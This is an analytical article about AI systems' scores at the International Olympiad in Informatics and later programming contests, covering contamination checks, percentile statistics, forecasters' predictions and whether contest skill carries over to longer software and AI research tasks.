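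Comparing scores across years is another way to check for contamination. In August 2025, Vals AI found similar scores on the 2024 and 2025 tasks and took this as a sign that contamination was low. This was weak evidence, because nearly all the scores were close to zero, which left little room for a difference. In 2026, many models did worst on the newest tasks. This was probably because those tasks were harder, not because the older ones were contaminated, since the students' scores fell that year too.

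According to Vals AI, the companies trained the models in its latest comparison before the 2026 tasks came out. If so, the perfect scores on those tasks cannot come from memory. But outsiders have to rely on the companies for the training dates, a problem that a run during the contest avoids.

In the table, "prospective" means that both the model and the method were fixed before the tasks became public.

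| System | Tasks | Candidate programs | Selection | Score | Gold cutoff | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 2024 | 10,000 per subtask | Clusters and scoring | 213 | About 360 | Yes |
| o3 | 2024 | 1,024 per task | Most computation | 395.64 | About 360 | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 entry | 2025 | Undisclosed | A model and a heuristic | 533.29 | 438.30 | Yes |
| GenCluster | 2025 | 5,000 per subtask | Clusters and tournament | 446.75 | 438.30 | No |
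| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2025 | Up to 2,000 per subtask | Rounds with feedback | 439.28 | 438.30 | No |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 2026 | 1,800 per task | Rounds with feedback | 535.40 | 361.12 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon | 2026 | One final program per task | None | 600 | 361.12 | No |

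## What the result told forecasters

OpenAI's result in August 2025 came too late to affect public forecasts of an AI gold medal at the IOI. Those forecasting questions had already closed because OpenAI had reported o3's score on the 2024 tasks six months earlier.

### Forecasts of an AI gold medal

qumeric (2022) posted *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* on Metaculus, a forecasting website, in September 2022. The rules allowed the AI unlimited computation but otherwise held it to the students' limits. The AI did not have to enter the olympiad and could instead be tested on the most recent IOI tasks, provided it had not seen them in training.

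The combined estimate of 41 forecasters was 28 November 2025. Metaculus set the actual date at 3 February 2025, so the forecasters were almost ten months too late. If the rules had required a run during the olympiad, OpenAI's August entry would have been the first to qualify, and the forecasters would have been off by about four months.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on the same event. One version of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* had a deadline at the end of 2024 and resolved NO. The gold-level score came less than five weeks after that deadline. One trader reported buying YES at under 10% in November and early December 2024, and later expected, wrongly, that some of the public would get access to o3 in time to test it before the deadline. A second version, with a deadline at the end of 2025, resolved YES on 18 April 2025, after a user pointed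 out the o3 result, which the other traders had apparently overlooked.

The August result was still better evidence than the o3 result that closed these questions, because its tasks were new, while the tasks o3 attempted had been public for months.

Older forecasts about mathematics were much further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The IOI result has no direct bearing on these forecasts, and it should not count as a second, independent surprise, because the strongest model in OpenAI's IOI entry had also earned the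 mathematics gold.

By the start of 2025, people who followed AI closely were making better predictions. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, covers a survey of 421 forecasters, most of whom were fairly new to the field and expected fast progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on a software benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual). The survey had no question about the IOI, but a gold medal in 2025 would probably have surprised this group much less than the superforecasters of 2022.

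### Two papers from June 2025

Two benchmark papers appeared about two months before the announcement, and they left readers with opposite impressions.

*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, tested 12 models on 235 problems from past IOIs and ICPC World Finals. The best model fully solved only 8.26% of the IOI tasks on a single attempt. With partial credit and the best of five attempts counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have won silver in one past year and bronze in five others. It scored 138 points on the 2024 tasks, where the gold cutoff was 360.

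The paper nevertheless predicted gold-medal performance "in the near future". Its tests gave some support for this, since models did better when they reasoned for longer and the researchers saw no sign that the gains had stopped. They also thought that allowing more than five attempts would raise the scores. The IOI result confirmed the prediction within about two months.

In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was still a significant gap between models and the best human programmers. With the help of olympiad medallists, they assembled 584 contest problems and sorted them by difficulty. The best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, which the researchers described as too hard for more than 99.9% of participants. Models did well on problems that reward knowledge of standard techniques and poorly on those that depend on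 a single new observation.

OpenAI's score does not contradict the paper's measurements. Those came from public models given one attempt and no tools, whereas the IOI entry used unreleased models with a terminal and many attempts. IOI tasks also give partial credit. The paper fairly described the models people could use that spring, but it was a poor guide to what AI companies would achieve by the end of the summer. Anyone who took the zero on hard problems as a sign that medals were years away was wrong.

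### From the 49th to the 98th percentile

OpenAI's entry placed in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, which The Decoder called a significant leap. The figures are accurate but a poor basis for a forecast.

A percentile is the share of contestants an entrant beats, so it depends on how closely the students' scores are bunched together. The 2025 medal cutoffs show how much this matters:

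| Step in 2025 | Contestants passed | Points needed | Points per 1% of contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze cutoff to silver cutoff | About 25% | 86.01 | 3.4 |
| Silver cutoff to gold cutoff | About 17% | 100.29 | 6.0 |
| Gold cutoff to first place | About 8% | 152.93 | 18 |

Near the top of the field, it took about five times as many points to pass another 1% of entrants as it did in the middle, so a small improvement by an average entrant looks dramatic in the rankings. In 2024, OpenAI's system scored 213 points, four short of bronze. Another 76 points would have taken it to the silver cutoff and past about a quarter of the students.

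A contestant's percentile barely changes near the top of the rankings. Only five students beat OpenAI's 2025 entry, so even a perfect score could have raised its percentile by no more than two percentile points. Newer models earned 600 points on the 2026 tasks, over 100 more than the best student, but they would have had the same percentile if they had won by one point.

Two results are also weak evidence of a trend. A straight line through the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025 would put OpenAI in the 147th in 2026, which is impossible. The tasks and OpenAI's methods also differed between the two years. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used in 2025. If it used far more than in 2024, part of the rise came from the extra computation rather than from better models.

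Dividing each score by that year's gold cutoff gives a slightly fairer comparison, because it allows for the difficulty of the tasks. OpenAI's 2024 entry earned about 59% of the cutoff and its 2025 entry 122%. Between the two, o3 earned about 110% on the 2024 tasks with the normal 50 submissions. By this measure, roughly four fifths of the year's gain had happened by February 2025. The August score was a smaller step than it looked from the headlines, so forecasters who had noticed o3 had less reason to change their minds.

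### What a general model adds

The change from a contest-specific model to general ones matters more to a forecaster than the percentile. A general model's high score is more likely to reflect abilities that are also useful for other tasks, whereas a high score from a model trained for one contest mainly shows that such preparation works.

In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alexander Wei, who worked on the mathematics entry with Hsu and Brown, said OpenAI's team had chosen general methods in the hope that they would also work outside mathematics. The IOI was an early public test of that hope, and the model passed without further training. The test was not very demanding, because olympiad programming relies on much the same kind of reasoning as olympiad mathematics.

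The IOI's tasks were also easier to verify than those at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that Brown attributed the mathematics result to new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. Mathematical proofs run to several pages, and OpenAI had three former medallists grade each one. The model had no tools for the mathematics problems. At the IOI, it could run its programs before submitting them, and an automatic grader checked the results. The score is therefore evidence that the model's reasoning carried over to programming, but it provides little evidence about Brown's larger claim on hard-to-verify tasks.

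Even the mathematics gold may not have shown new abilities. Four days before the IOI announcement, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that the five problems the models solved were unusually easy for that olympiad. On a difficulty scale devised by US team coach Evan Chen, all five were rated 25 or lower. The sixth, which no AI system solved, was rated 50. Google had already reported in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five proofs.

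This objection applies less to the IOI, where subtasks spread out the scores. OpenAI's system earned full marks on the task Obstacles for a Llama, on which the best silver medallist scored 37. But the IOI result is weaker evidence of reliability, because the system could make up to 50 submissions per task and OpenAI has not said how many it needed.

### Later contests and Brown's forecast

The ICPC World Finals gave a better idea of reliability. The contestants are teams of university students, and a team gets credit for a problem only if its program solves it completely. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that its models solved all 12 problems, 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The best human team solved 11. GPT-5, which was already public, produced correct answers to 11 problems, while an experimental model solved the remaining one and chose what to submit.

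This result confirmed that the IOI score was no fluke, but OpenAI announced it only five weeks later, too soon to show how fast the models were improving. Many forecasters remained cautious. In October 2025, according to figures beside a Metaculus question by RyanBeck (2024), the median forecast from 141 people was still May 2027 for an AI that solves over 80% of competition-level coding problems on its first try. OpenAI's contest systems did not settle that question, because they could generate many candidate solutions before submitting one.

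The AtCoder World Tour Finals, a yearly contest in Japan for about a dozen of the world's best programmers, allow a comparison over a full year. The heuristic division asks contestants for the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem. The algorithm division requires exact and efficient solutions, as the IOI does.

An OpenAI model came second in the heuristic division in July 2025, a few weeks before the IOI. But OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). So a system could be close to a gold medal among school students and still be unable to compete with the best adults on similar problems.

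In 2026 OpenAI won both divisions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Two of the five problems went unsolved by any human. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company could not have solved most of the five.

Someone who saw AI place sixth at the IOI and expected it to beat every human within a year would have been right. But the score alone gave little reason to predict one year rather than three, and according to Minaiev, much of the necessary progress came in 2026.

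Brown forecast more specifically that by the following year, the model itself might do better than any scaffold the team could devise. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI said it used no specially built scaffold at the ICPC a month later. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra had earned full marks on the IOI tasks in Vals AI's test with one final program per task, so a selection step could not have raised its score, though the test let the model run and revise its own code. At AtCoder in 2026, on much harder problems, OpenAI still used a small scaffold to give its model more computation.

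Brown was right about the direction and roughly right about the date for IOI-level problems. On harder problems, OpenAI still found a scaffold useful almost a year later. OpenAI has not published a proper test, which would compare the same model with and without a scaffold on the same tasks.

### Longer tasks and work that is harder to check

In eWeek's *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*, OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky described contests as a way to measure progress, not an end in themselves. Contests measure performance on problems that, unlike most paid work, are short and self-contained, with a precise statement and an automatic grader.

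The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. In October 2025, two months after the IOI announcement, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the figure was 16.1% (Import AI, 2026). Many of these projects involve little programming, so a low score does not contradict a high one at the IOI. But the scores do show that forecasters could infer little from a medal about the share of ordinary work that AI could do.

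For software, a more useful measure is the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Nine days after the IOI announcement, Greenblatt (2025) used it to review the year's progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen good arguments for a jump in the time horizon to eight hours by then, especially on programming tasks that are easy to verify. He found that progress was somewhat faster than before, but there had been no very large jump. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

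A rough calculation suggests that the IOI result fits this steady trend. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and doubling every 135 days would have brought it to around two hours by August. IOI contestants have five hours for three tasks, or 100 minutes each. The comparison is loose, because METR's tasks are different and IOI contestants are exceptionally skilled, but the length of the tasks doesn't suggest a break from the trend.

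The exponential growth has continued. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are improving rapidly at tasks relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest test includes tasks that take humans far longer than the original ones.

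The test also has tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

A similar gap appears in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, in which an AI learns from its earlier mistakes, but they could run experiments worth thousands of dollars in computing time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Minaiev had described the model that won at AtCoder as comparable to GPT-5.6, so models of about the same strength could beat the world's best contest programmers and still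 fall far short of the method in one good research paper. The experiment covered a single research problem, and models may do better on others.

### Early sign or narrow skill

The IOI result can be read as an early sign of general progress. The same model did well in mathematics and programming without being trained for either contest, and success on longer software tasks and freelance projects followed within about a year. Programming also matters more than most skills because AI companies use it to build better AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research.

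On the other reading, contest programming is a narrow skill that is unusually easy to train and check. Reinforcement learning needs rewards, and a grader can supply millions of them with little effort by running programs on test cases. Easy checking also helps during the contest, when a system can write many programs and discard those that fail. A model choosing a research direction has neither advantage, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

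The two readings differ on how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work. The evidence so far fits partial transfer with a delay. Success on freelance projects rose more than sixfold in nine months, which is hard to explain if nothing carries over. But full transfer should also have made the models that dominate programming contests good at designing evaluations and inventing training methods, and in late 2026 they were not. For a forecaster in August 2025, the IOI score was therefore a good reason to expect rapid gains on software tasks with clear tests, but a much weaker reason to expect an automated researcher soon.
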